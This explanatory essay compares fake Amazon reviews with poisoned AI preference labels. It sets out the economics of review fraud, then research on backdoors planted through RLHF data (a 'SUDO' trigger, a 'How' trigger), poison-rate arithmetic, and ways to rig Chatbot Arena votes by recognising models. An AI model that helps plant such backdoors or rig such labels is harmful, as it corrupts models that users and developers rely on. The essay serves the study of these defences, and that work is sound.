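# Where the comparison between fake reviews and poisoned AI preference labels breaks down

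## What is being compared, and what is the comparison meant to show?

Online shops and review sites rank products and businesses by customers' stars and comments. Companies that build AI chatbots also collect human opinions, but less publicly. They pay people to read two answers from a model and pick the better one, then train the model on those picks. Both systems depend on strangers giving honest judgements, and in both somebody might gain from dishonest ones. Sellers have bought false reviews for years. It is much less clear whether anyone will buy false judgements of AI answers, and the history of review fraud is an obvious place to look for a hint.

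Rating manipulation means buying or faking public reviews or votes to change the score of a product or other listed item. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani explain in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* that the US Federal Trade Commission counts a review as fake if its writer intends to mislead, including any review whose writer is compensated only for expressing a particular sentiment. A preference label is a person's choice of the better of two model responses to the same prompt. People paid to make these choices are called annotators, and most are contractors for data-labelling companies.

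### How a seller buys a fake review

Most researchers on review fraud have had to guess which reviews were fake. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) is based on direct observation of sellers buying them. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants recorded about 1,500 products from private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The team then tracked those products' ratings, reviews, prices, search positions and sales ranks on Amazon.

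The fake review groups were easy to find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, the search turned up about 23 groups, averaging some 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day each. Many sellers and reviewers belonged to several groups, so totals across groups overstate the trade. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them.

To buy a fake review, a seller posts a photo of a product, such as a cordless vacuum, with the words "need reviews", and an interested member replies by private message. The seller sends search keywords instead of a link, because a link might alert Amazon's fraud detection. The reviewer finds the vacuum by searching and pays the full price. Sellers usually ask the reviewer to wait ten days before posting a five-star review, preferably with a long text and photos. After the review is posted, the seller refunds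 the price through PayPal, in most cases with the fee and sales tax on top. For about 15% of products the seller added a commission, $6.24 on average. Since the reviewer really bought the vacuum, Amazon marks the review as a "Verified Purchase". Sellers accept only reviewers in the United States who have an Amazon account and a record of past reviews.

The seller gets most of the refunded price back from Amazon as the proceeds of a sale. The true cost of a fake review is therefore the cost of making the product plus whatever Amazon, PayPal and the tax authorities take. He and colleagues turn this into a break-even count. Let λ be the seller's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, and take sales tax at 6.56%, PayPal's fee at 2.9% and Amazon's commission at 8%. Without an extra commission to the reviewer, one fake review pays for itself once it brings in this many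 genuine sales:

(1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, the answer is 2.4 sales. For a better-made rival at the same price that costs $20 to make, it is 8.1. The formula leaves out the risk of a ban, but it explains why the trade suits cheap goods with high margins. It also explains why sellers have little reason to buy one-star reviews of competitors' products, because they would pay the competitor's full price each time and share the benefit with every other rival.

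Sellers tended to start recruiting reviewers when sales were slipping. Around the first Facebook post, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to roughly 20. The gain in stars began to fade after two weeks, but the better position in Amazon's search results largely remained two months after the campaign ended. Few of these products were struggling newcomers. Their mean starting rating was 4.4, slightly above that of competing products, and only 94 were in their first month on the site. Sellers need many reviews to move a rating, because on a plain average one extra five-star review lifts a product with 45 reviews (the sample median) and a 4.4 rating by only about a hundredth of a star.

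A rise in sales around a campaign is weak evidence that the fake reviews caused it, because many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time. Amazon accidentally created a natural experiment in mid-March 2020, when it deleted reviews on a much larger scale than usual. Sellers who had just begun recruiting reviewers got little or nothing for their money. As a control group, He and colleagues used the 74 products whose first recruiting post fell between two weeks before 15 March and one week after it. They compared these with 1,307 products whose sellers had recruited at other times, after matching the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews. Amazon targeted particular reviewers rather than particular products, which makes the control group look closer to random.

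The study measured sales rank, where a lower number means more sales. The control products' rank worsened by about 22%. Compared with them, the other products' rank improved by about 31%, leaving it about 16% better than before their campaigns. (The 2021 text prints 45.5% instead of 31%, but its own coefficient, −0.375 in logarithms, works out at 31%.) The 16% is a change in rank, not a direct measure of units sold. The control group was small, with 74 products, and the purge coincided with the first weeks of the pandemic in the United States, when shopping habits changed abruptly. A placebo test gives some reassurance, since the difference between the groups vanished when the researchers moved the assumed purge date four weeks earlier or later.

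*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a short summary of the same research by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, reports that the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in the eight weeks after the last Facebook post, as one-star reviews increased. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after it stopped. Some economists had argued that fake reviews could work like advertising, bought mainly by good sellers who expect satisfied customers to supply good reviews later. The lower ratings are evidence against that idea, and the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2022 concludes that mostly low-quality products use fake reviews.

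Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the sample, with a mean delay of over 100 days and a median of 53. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, so most sellers had made their sales well before the deletions. The research assistants could see only sellers who advertised in groups that a stranger could find. Well-known brands hardly appear in the study, either because they don't buy fake reviews or because they buy them more discreetly.

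### From one choice to a trained model

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator chose. Suppose someone asks how to free a stuck screw, and a model writes a three-sentence response, A, and a full-page response, B. If the annotator picks A, the dataset stores the prompt, A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. Picking one response always marks down the other, so an annotator can demote a response without any extra step, while an Amazon seller who wants to demote a rival's product needs to take one.

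The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard sequence. Developers first fine-tune a raw language model on examples of instructions and good answers. They then train a copy of the fine-tuned model on preference labels to make the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score.

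The link between labels and scores is a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to lower the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the choices in the dataset. Suppose the half-trained model already scores A two points above B, which gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. An honest label for A adds a loss of 0.13 and hardly moves the scores, while a false label for B adds 2.13 and pushes the scores about seven times as hard in the opposite direction. Where the model already has the right answer, a single false label therefore has more effect than a single honest one, although in a real dataset many honest labels on similar pairs push the other way.

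Once the reward model is trained, the developers freeze it and use it to train the language model. The language model writes new responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that score higher. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point, because without one it tends to start producing nonsense. In this method, an annotator's choice affects the language model only through the reward model, which scores responses that no annotator has read.

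Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but calculates the score gap d from the language model itself. For each response, it takes the logarithm of the model's current probability of writing that response divided by its probability before this training. The gap is the result for A minus the result for B, multiplied by a constant. Training on a label raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both methods train on the same triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, so the same false label can enter either method's data.

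### What an attacker does to the labels

Poisoning means deliberately putting false examples or labels into training data to change what the model does. The change can be general, as when Wang and colleagues tried to make a model give longer answers to everything. This is a realistic aim because commercial services commonly charge more for longer answers.

The change can also stay hidden most of the time. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or feature, called the trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), an early experiment on poisoned preference labels, the trigger was a secret word such as "SUDO" at the end of a prompt, which made the model comply with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues object that this gives the attacker too much power, since annotators can usually change only the ranking of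 the responses and cannot add a secret word to the prompt. Their own backdoor used a trigger that was already in the data, questions beginning with "How". Rating fraud has no close counterpart, because a five-star review raises the score that every shopper sees, and a seller cannot make it appear only when a shopper types a certain word.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls, so it depends on which examples are counted. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), an attack that adds poisoned preference data to public datasets, the same 2,000 poisoned items made up 4.6% of the preference pairs in one dataset and 2.3% of the examples for the earlier fine-tuning step. Poison rates from two experiments can be compared directly only if they count the same kind of examples.

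### The inference, and six reasons to doubt it

The inference being tested is that because people have sold false reviews at scale, people will also sell false labels. The evidence that people sell false reviews is solid. Besides the Facebook trade, Watson and colleagues cite figures from Yelp and TripAdvisor, which remove up to 9% of submitted reviews in a typical year as fraudulent or not credible. The same article repeats a less firm industry estimate that around 30% of online reviews may be fake. There is no comparable evidence that people will sell false labels. Experiments on poisoned labels show that false labels can change a model, but in the three experiments above the researchers played the attacker themselves and altered or extended public datasets, so they did not have to find an annotator willing to take a bribe or a client willing to pay one.

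Few writers have compared fake reviews with poisoned preference labels. *Data Leverage* (2020), a framework for how members of the public can use their data to put pressure on technology companies, treats false reviews as a form of data poisoning, but it predates the use of RLHF in commercial chatbots. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) considers attackers who plant preference labels by creating fake user accounts or taking over real ones, a method familiar from rating fraud. Neither work examines whether the economics of review fraud also apply to preference poisoning. A full comparison has to draw on two separate literatures, marketing research on review fraud and machine-learning research on poisoned data.

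When researchers compare dishonest annotators to another group of people, they tend to choose voters. Wang and colleagues invoke the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result in voting theory that under almost any voting rule with three or more options, a voter can sometimes benefit from misstating a preference. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with scores from 0 to 10. Two evaluators give a response 6, and a third thinks it deserves 3. An honest score would make the average 5, but by reporting 0 the third evaluator lowers it to 4, closer to the preferred 3. If the system takes the median instead, the result is 6 whatever the third evaluator reports, so lying doesn't help. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that most work on RLHF with diverse annotators assumes they answer truthfully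 and leaves out their incentives.

The voter parallel includes a motive that the fake-review parallel leaves out. The third evaluator lies out of conviction and needs no buyer, payment or proof of delivery. Showing that selling labels is impractical would therefore not rule out false labels in general, because annotators with strong opinions might still slant their answers without being paid.

The Amazon study shows what a market for fake reviews needs. The buyer has to find people willing to lie, direct them to the right product, confirm that the review is posted before paying, and earn the money back before the platform removes the fake reviews. Preference labels differ from reviews in six ways that could make one of these steps fail, or change how much damage a false judgement does once someone has sold it.

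- Vetting and contracts: a data-labelling company hires its annotators and can dismiss them, whereas Amazon lets ordinary customers review what they have bought.
- Random assignment: an annotator judges whatever pair of responses comes up, so a buyer cannot send that person to a chosen item as a seller sends a reviewer to a particular vacuum cleaner.
- No visible effect: a review appears on a public page where the seller can check it before refunding the price, while a label disappears into a company's private dataset.
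- Indirect payoff: a seller with better ratings sells more vacuum cleaners within weeks, but the buyer of a false label has to profit from the behaviour of a model that belongs to someone else.
- Spread through a model: a false review shifts the score of one listing, and a false label can alter how a model responds to prompts that its annotator never saw.
- Difficulty of reversal: Amazon can delete a review and recalculate an average, but deleting a label from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it.

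Vetting, random assignment, invisibility and the indirect payoff would help the defender if they hold up, while the spread of a false label and the difficulty of reversing it would help the attacker.

The six differences do not always occur together. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, shows users two responses from randomly selected models, hides which model wrote which, and asks for a vote. It has random assignment, but its voters have no contracts, and an attacker can see the effect of rigged votes on the public leaderboard. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), roughly a thousand votes were enough to alter the ranking in an offline simulation of the site without bot protection. The research team then worked with the site's developers on defences that make such an attack substantially more expensive.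 One of the datasets in *Best-of-Venom* is even closer to fake reviews. Its 349,000 training pairs come from the up- and down-votes of an online community, so anyone who rigged those votes was also writing false preference labels, possibly without knowing it.

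## Do vetting and contracts keep attackers out?

Posting a fake review on Amazon takes little more than a customer account, and in the Facebook trade in fake reviews, the dishonest sellers were the most selective about reviewers. Paid work judging model responses is harder to get into. Applicants must pass a hiring process and work under a contract, and the company can monitor their work, withhold pay and end the contract.

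### Getting hired

Outlier is a platform, owned by the large data-labelling company Scale AI, where freelancers write prompts and judge model responses. A journalist who looked into an Outlier job describes the requirements in The Tynan Files, an undated newsletter. The job paid slightly better than fast-food work, and the advertisement asked for at least a bachelor's degree from a top-50 university. Applicants had to send a résumé, a cover letter and their grades, agree to a background check and a short video interview, and pass an exam.

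Mercor, which supplies contractors to OpenAI and other AI developers, claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. According to bianet, a Turkish news site, Mercor and its competitors put applicants through a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses what they say and how they say it, including their pacing and "ums". If every applicant had the same chance, an attacker would need 50 to 100 applications on average to get one person in. An attacker with real expertise should need fewer, because the interview tests skill and they could pass it honestly. But expertise doesn't guarantee a contract. On Reddit, people with doctorates who failed to get one complain that they see no pattern in who gets hired.

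Companies also check who the applicant is. Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier, the company may collect images of an annotator's government ID along with selfies or video, and take facial measurements from them. It may do this at sign-up and at regular intervals afterward. The repeat checks matter because an account can change hands after sign-up. Scale AI may also obtain a taxpayer number through its payment firm, tell clients that it has confirmed someone's identity, and give personal information to the police to prevent fraud.

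These checks seem to have become stricter. The July 2024 update of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) mentions proof of identity only "in certain instances" and doesn't mention repeated face checks. Both policies list what the company may do, but not how often it does it. Scale AI had good reason to make the checks stricter. One of its programmes was supposed to supply Google with expert judgement, but according to internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained and Futurism summarised, contributors flooded it with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and AI-generated text.

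### Working under contract

Once hired, annotators must follow rules that ordinary reviewers don't face. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* require them to complete every task themselves, honestly and to the best of their ability, and to pass any qualification test a project requires. They may not share their login details, open a second account, or buy or sell accounts. CrowdGen, the data company Appen's labelling platform, has similar rules. It also bans collusion between workers and allows subcontracting only with its agreement. Deliberately choosing the worse of two responses would break the honesty rule on either platform.

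Outlier also has confidentiality rules that forbid annotators to name its clients, keep copies of project material, or show instructions and screenshots to anyone outside the project. Annotators often don't know who the client is. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that labelling platforms commonly advertise projects under nicknames and do not disclose the final client.

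Some Outlier projects also monitor annotators' screens. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 company notice about a tool that takes a screenshot roughly once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale AI deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it wants them for an investigation. If the software detects a violation, the company may suspend the account or withhold pay, in severe cases based on a single screenshot. Annotators can refuse the monitoring, but then they cannot do paid work on projects that require it.

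The privacy group noyb alleges much more extensive surveillance in complaints it filed against Scale AI in four EU countries in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, a Reuters report, noyb claims that up to 19 trackers follow people at work on Outlier and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. It also objects to repeated, unexplained identity checks. Scale AI rejects the complaints and says its verification and monitoring protect against fraud. As of early November, regulators had not found any wrongdoing.

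Some annotators work in offices, where it is much harder for one person to stand in for another. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman who labelled data for Meta at the Nairobi office of Sama, an outsourcing firm. She checked in with a biometric scan each night, and two systems tracked her attendance and output. She recalls that the company searched for the source of the leak after a Swedish newspaper revealed what annotators could see through Meta's camera glasses.

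How strict the vetting and contracts are depends on which company does the hiring. SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, according to Arends. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. An AI developer therefore relies on checks that other firms carry out, and an attacker who doesn't mind which model the labels end up in can apply to the least careful firm.

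### Contractors removed for using AI

Companies do enforce at least one of their rules, the ban on using AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI's models. Part of their work is to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the responses without using AI. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using it, and one called this "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another contractor admitted to using AI and showed Cox what looked like a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

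Other contractors try to catch people who use AI. They are told not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI writing, and suspiciously fast completion. They must not tell the people they review what made them suspicious, since that would make the next offence easier to hide. Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, told him that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Mindrift, another labelling platform, threatens to deactivate accounts, cancel payments and impose permanent bans.

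This is good evidence that second reviewers catch some cheats and that companies act on what they find, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a poisoner. The people who lost their jobs had all passed the vetting, and nobody knows how many others used AI without getting caught. Most of the warning signs are features of written work, while a preference label can be a single choice between A and B, with no wording or punctuation for a reviewer to check. A reviewer can see that someone chose unusually fast, but a false choice made at a normal pace looks much like an honest mistake, at least until someone compares it with other annotators' choices. One contractor told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training.

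### Accounts for sale

People who can't get through the hiring process, or who live in the wrong country, can try to buy access to someone else's account. In AlgorithmWatch's undercover investigation *Scams and Shadow Workers*, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers found people in Facebook and WhatsApp groups offering accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen and similar platforms, many described as verified and "ready to task". Platforms pay much more for the same work in Europe and the United States than in Kenya or India, so an account in a European's name is valuable to someone in Nairobi. Some account holders sell their accounts, while others keep them, let somebody else do the work, and split the earnings.

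The reporters first posed as a man with a Spanish phone number and Spanish ID. A dealer with a Kenyan number, whom the article calls Felix, wanted to open an Outlier account in that man's name. He claimed to obtain ten such accounts a day. Felix started the registration, and Outlier sent a verification message to the Spanish phone. The reporters broke off contact when the platform asked for a photo ID, so they did not find out whether the identity check would have stopped him.

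The reporters' attempt to buy an account went worse. Another dealer, Rehan, asked $70 for one that supposedly earned $35 an hour. They paid, and he asked for another $30. They paid that too, but refused when he asked for $50 more, and he never handed over the account. This suggests that some of the trade is fraud against people trying to buy accounts, so dealers' claims about their stock are poor evidence of how many working accounts exist.

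In a second test, the reporters posed as a Romanian who wanted someone to work on his Outlier account for 40% of the earnings. An Indian offered to sell access to his own account for $25. Six people in Kenya also responded, and several had experience. Victor, who said he trained language models on English-language accounts, showed evidence that he had worked on a Canadian one the week before. He said its owner let him keep half the money. Jonathan showed images from an Italian account that included dates and project names. This is better evidence than a dealer's advertisement, although the reporters saw only what the two men chose to show them.

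Mugo, who said he managed a team of taskers, couldn't work out why Outlier kept flagging his accounts as fraudulent. It had blocked 40 of them. If his number is right, Outlier's first checks missed dozens of accounts that later checks caught. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also told the reporters that the company had begun banning far more people and investigating the account rings on Facebook. When the reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the people doing the work, it did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

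A second investigation, by Business Insider, found the same trade on a larger scale. It counted at least 100 Facebook groups offering access to "real and fake" AI training accounts, according to a passage reprinted in the news digest Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. Amazon reviews are also traded in Facebook groups, but an Amazon seller pays for a particular opinion about a particular product, while someone who buys an Outlier account pays for access to work and has no stake in which response wins.

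The account trade is good evidence that people who should not have access to labelling work sometimes get it. But the buyers in both investigations wanted wages, and neither investigation reported a buyer who used an account to plant false labels. Buyers also have a reason to label well, since a suspended account earns nothing and Victor blamed other people's suspensions on poor-quality work. Similar markets exist where there is no training data to corrupt. Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025) reported on accounts that let drivers and couriers avoid background checks.

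A poisoner might still use the same market, and determined groups do put effort into fake job applications. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025) reported that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were fabricating applicants for remote jobs, mainly in IT and software. Their behaviour resembled schemes publicly linked to North Korea, though OpenAI could not determine where they were or whether they had succeeded. The report is not about data labelling, but it does show that a platform that hires strangers remotely has to expect some applicants with more resources than a student looking for extra income.

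### What a contract adds

Vetting targets strangers, but Amazon sellers recruited real customers in good standing to write fake reviews. The equivalent in data labelling would be bribing an annotator who has passed every check. An ID scan wouldn't prevent that, and the main protection is how much the annotator has to lose.

An Amazon reviewer who gets caught may lose an account and its old reviews, but Amazon never paid for those reviews, so it has no wages to hold back. An annotator may lose unpaid earnings and all future work on the platform. The company also knows the annotator's legal name, face and tax number, so it can more easily refuse a new application, sue, or go to the police. These threats are credible because companies already remove people for the lesser offence of using AI, although none of the removals Cox describes led to a lawsuit or prosecution.

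The deterrent is worth only as much as the job. Let V be the pay that an annotator would lose if caught, p the chance of getting caught, and L any further loss such as legal damages. On average, the annotator then risks

p × (V + L)

Suppose an annotator earns $35 an hour for 20 hours a week, expects the work to last another ten weeks, and thinks the chance of getting caught is one in ten. Leaving legal damages aside, the expected loss is $700, a tenth of the $7,000 in future pay. It is much smaller if the work is about to dry up. A freelancer who spoke to bianet went from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, because the client had tripled the number of people on the project. With three hours left at the same rate, the expected loss would be about $10. Outlier, Mercor and their competitors save money by keeping annotators replaceable, but this weakens one of their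 protections. Chatbot Arena voters are unpaid, so their expected loss is close to zero.

The trade in accounts also weakens the deterrent. When someone in Nairobi works through an Italian's account, the name, ID and tax number on file belong to the Italian, who may never see the labels. A ban still costs the worker the income from that account, but the legal threat falls mainly on the Italian. Repeated face checks help if the platform carries them out, because the Italian has to keep turning up.

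Scale AI logs which tasks each account has completed, and on monitored projects it can keep screenshots for an investigation. If one label turns out to be deliberately false, the company can review everything else the account submitted. Amazon can do something similar, but a customer might review a few products a year, while an annotator may judge hundreds of responses on a single project, which gives an investigator far more to compare. A shared account's record is harder to interpret because it may contain the work of several people with different habits, only one of whom may have lied.

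## Does random assignment stop an attacker from choosing a target?

Labelling platforms usually choose which pairs of responses each annotator sees, so someone who pays annotators to mislabel can't send them to a chosen item, as a seller can send fake reviewers to a particular vacuum. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to give worse answers about one medicine has to wait until a dishonest annotator is given a question about it.

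### What random assignment costs the attacker

Suppose an attacker controls a share s of the preference labels. If the platform assigns pairs at random, the attacker also controls, on average, a share s of the labels on any one topic. For example, suppose a developer collects 100,000 pairs, and 100 of them (0.1%) are about the medicine. An attacker with s = 1% judges 1,000 pairs, and on average one of them is about the medicine. About 1 in 100 labels on the topic is then false. The number of pairs the attacker sees on the topic varies by chance. There is a 37% chance of seeing none and an 8% chance of seeing three or more.

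To plant ten false labels about the medicine, the attacker would need to control about 10,000 labels. That would take one annotator 100 working days at 100 pairs a day, whereas a seller who wants ten reviews can buy just ten. The attacker doesn't have to pay for all this work, though, because the labelling company pays the annotator's wages. The annotator can also judge the 9,990 pairs on other subjects honestly, so a supervisor who checks a sample will probably find nothing wrong.

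Random assignment is much less of an obstacle when the target is broad. When Wang and colleagues tried to make a model give longer answers to everything, every pair was useful to them. Their backdoor for questions beginning with "How" had a narrower target, though still a broader one than in the medicine example. If a tenth of all prompts begin that way, an annotator with 1,000 labels sees about 100 of them. Those are only 1% of such questions, but they allow a hundred times as many false labels as in the medicine example.

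Assignment may also be random only within a project. Data companies recruit people with particular expertise, and a developer might send all 100 questions about the medicine to a pool of 20 pharmacists. Each pharmacist would judge about five, so one dishonest pharmacist would control 5% of the labels on that topic without labeling any of the other 99,900 pairs. In effect, an attacker could choose the topic by choosing which job to apply for, although the job would be harder to get because pharmacists would have to prove their qualifications.

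### Three annotators for each pair

A developer can make false labels rarer by asking three annotators to judge each pair and keeping the majority's choice. If honest annotators always agree, the attacker now needs at least two of the three labels on the same pair. The probability of holding exactly two is 3s²(1 − s), and the probability of holding all three is s³. Together they come to

3s² − 2s³

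If the attacker controls 1% of labels (s = 1%), this chance is about 0.03%, compared with 1% when each pair has a single label. In the medicine example, the chance of any false result among the 100 pairs would be about 3%. To average one false result per 100 pairs again, the attacker would need 5.9% of all labels. The developer now collects 300,000 labels, so the attacker would need about 17,700 instead of 1,000.

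The formula describes an attacker who works through several accounts. A lone annotator can never outvote two honest colleagues who agree, as long as the platform doesn't give the same person the same pair twice. People trade Outlier accounts, so a platform might mistake one person with two accounts for two independent annotators. Collecting three labels per pair also makes specialist projects harder to attack. If two of the 20 pharmacists colluded, they would both be assigned to a given pair only 1.6% of the time.

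But honest annotators often disagree, and then a single false label can decide the result. Suppose each honest annotator has a 75% chance of picking the better response, independently of the others. Three honest annotators will reach the wrong majority on about 16% of pairs. If a dishonest annotator who always picks the worse response replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both of the others are right, so it is wrong on about 44% of pairs. An attacker can choose to lie only on close calls like these, where a lie is also hardest to distinguish from a mistake. Majority voting therefore protects well against obviously bad choices, such as preferring a response that recommends a dangerous dose, but less well against a subtle slant.

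It is also expensive. A developer who can afford 100,000 labels gets only about 33,000 different pairs if each one needs three.

### When the annotator writes the prompt

The discussion so far has assumed that the attacker has no influence over the prompts. That assumption does not hold for the preference data Anthropic released in 2022. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* points out that the annotator who chose each prompt also ranked the two responses to it.

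An attacker with 1% of the labels could then write 1,000 prompts about the medicine and rank every pair of responses falsely. The honest annotators would contribute about 99 pairs on the same topic, so about 91% of the 1,099 pairs would be false. With random assignment, only about one of the attacker's 1,000 labels was a false label on the topic.

Rando and Tramèr's "SUDO" backdoor depends on annotators writing their own prompts, because the attacker has to put the secret word into the prompt. Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, so the language model trains on prompts that contain the secret word. An annotator who writes prompts can therefore influence both the reward model's training data and the prompts the language model later trains on.

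In a footnote, Rando and Tramèr suggest that one annotator could choose the prompt and another rank the responses. They add that Anthropic's researchers did not explore this because they got good results with one annotator per prompt. With the two jobs separated, the attacker can still write 1,000 prompts about the medicine, but randomly chosen colleagues will judge the responses, and about 990 of their labels will be honest. About 11 of the 1,099 labels on the topic would then be false, which is 1% again.

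Separating prompt writing from ranking doesn't keep the attacker's prompts out of the data, so a trigger word could still get in. But most rankings of answers to prompts with that word would be honest, so the reward model would be unlikely to learn to favor harmful answers when the word appears.

Both arrangements appear in recent descriptions of the work. The OpenAI contractors who spoke to 404 Media in 2026 rate responses in real ChatGPT conversations, so ChatGPT users wrote the prompts. Freelancers on Outlier both write prompts and judge responses, although they may not do both for the same pair. If they do, a developer can still ask someone else to rank the responses again, or count how many prompts on each topic come from the same account. In the medicine example, a topic that should have about 100 pairs would have 1,099, almost all from one source, but someone would have to think of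 counting prompts about that medicine to notice.

### Recognising a model on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, random assignment makes it harder to target a particular model but doesn't rule it out. Anyone can take part, and users write their own prompts, as Anthropic's annotators did in 2022. The site pairs models at random and hides their names, so someone who wants to promote a particular model has to wait for it to appear and then recognise it.

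The simplest way to recognise a model is to ask it, "Who are you?" According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, this identified each of seven models more than 90% of the time, although the answer usually gave only the family name, such as "Llama". The site already discards votes when a response reveals the model's name, so the researchers also tried a method that doesn't rely on names.

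The researchers collected 50 responses to each prompt from each of 22 models. They then trained a simple classifier for each target model to tell its responses from the others by the words used. With the best prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time. Prompts about mathematics and prompts in languages other than English worked particularly well. A classifier using only the number of words in a response was right 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

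The 95% figure depends on the attacker choosing the prompt. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried to identify models from responses to ordinary prompts in Arena's public data. They also had to pick the right model from a list of candidates, which is harder than deciding whether a response came from one model. Their method was right more than 80% of the time for models whose weights anyone can download, but about 40% to 50% for models available only through a company's paid service.

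Once an attacker can recognise the target, random pairing mainly slows the attack. The Google-led team simulated the rest of the attack on about 1.7 million historical votes, assuming the attacker recognised the target with 95% accuracy. Moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes. To cast them, the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts, because the target appeared in only about one in 65 comparisons. That is the rate expected by chance when each comparison shows two of about 130 models.

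Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts. Near the bottom of the board, where models have received fewer votes, a model could climb four places with 381 votes and 24,000 prompts. Similarly, a few fake five-star reviews change a product's average more when it has few reviews.

A paid annotator could not realistically work through 45,000 pairs to reach 696 useful ones, which would take 1,500 hours at two minutes a pair. A computer program can submit 45,000 prompts much more cheaply, and an Arena user can leave a comparison without voting. The team estimated that without defences the attack would cost about $440, almost all of it for training the classifier. Random pairing alone is therefore weak protection on a public site, and much of its value in paid labelling comes from the working time an annotator has to spend on every pair.

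But an attacker who wants to corrupt a topic doesn't need a classifier, because the prompt shows the annotator what the topic is. Random assignment can only make the attacker see prompts on that topic less often.

### Voting on other models

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a target model's rank by voting in comparisons where it doesn't appear. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate scores from all the votes together. Suppose the target is just behind a rival, and the site pairs the rival with a weak model. A vote for the weak model lowers the rival's score, which helps the target overtake it. A vote can also help if neither the target nor the rival appears, because the target's past wins count for more when a model it has often beaten gains a higher score. A vote against a rival costs no more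 than any other vote, unlike a bad review of a competitor's product on Amazon.

Min and colleagues claim that their method can improve a model's rank with only hundreds of rigged votes, but their main experiments on the full board used 20,000. With that many votes, an attacker who voted only when the target appeared moved it up by an average of four places, and one who voted strategically in every comparison moved it up by about ten. The test was idealised because the attacker always knew which models were responding. The targets were also mid-table or lower, where the gaps between models tend to be easier to cross. When the researchers kept the target out of all the new comparisons, strategic voting still lifted it by five or six places.

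The "hundreds" also sound less impressive beside the Google-led team's 45,000 because the two papers count differently. Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, even when the attacker abstains. The Google-led team counts only the comparisons in which the attacker recognises the target and votes on it, and reports the total number of prompts separately.

The researchers then tried a more realistic version with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, where the attacker had to recognise the models with a classifier. An attack that used the full voting history raised the target by about five places on average, and one that used only the public scores raised it by about three.

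The two studies disagree on how many votes an attacker needs to change a ranking, but both find that random pairing doesn't protect the ranking if the attacker can vote on every comparison and identify the models. This finding doesn't apply directly to preference labels, because a reward model learns from all its labels at once and has no rankings to flip, whereas first place on a leaderboard can depend on a narrow lead.

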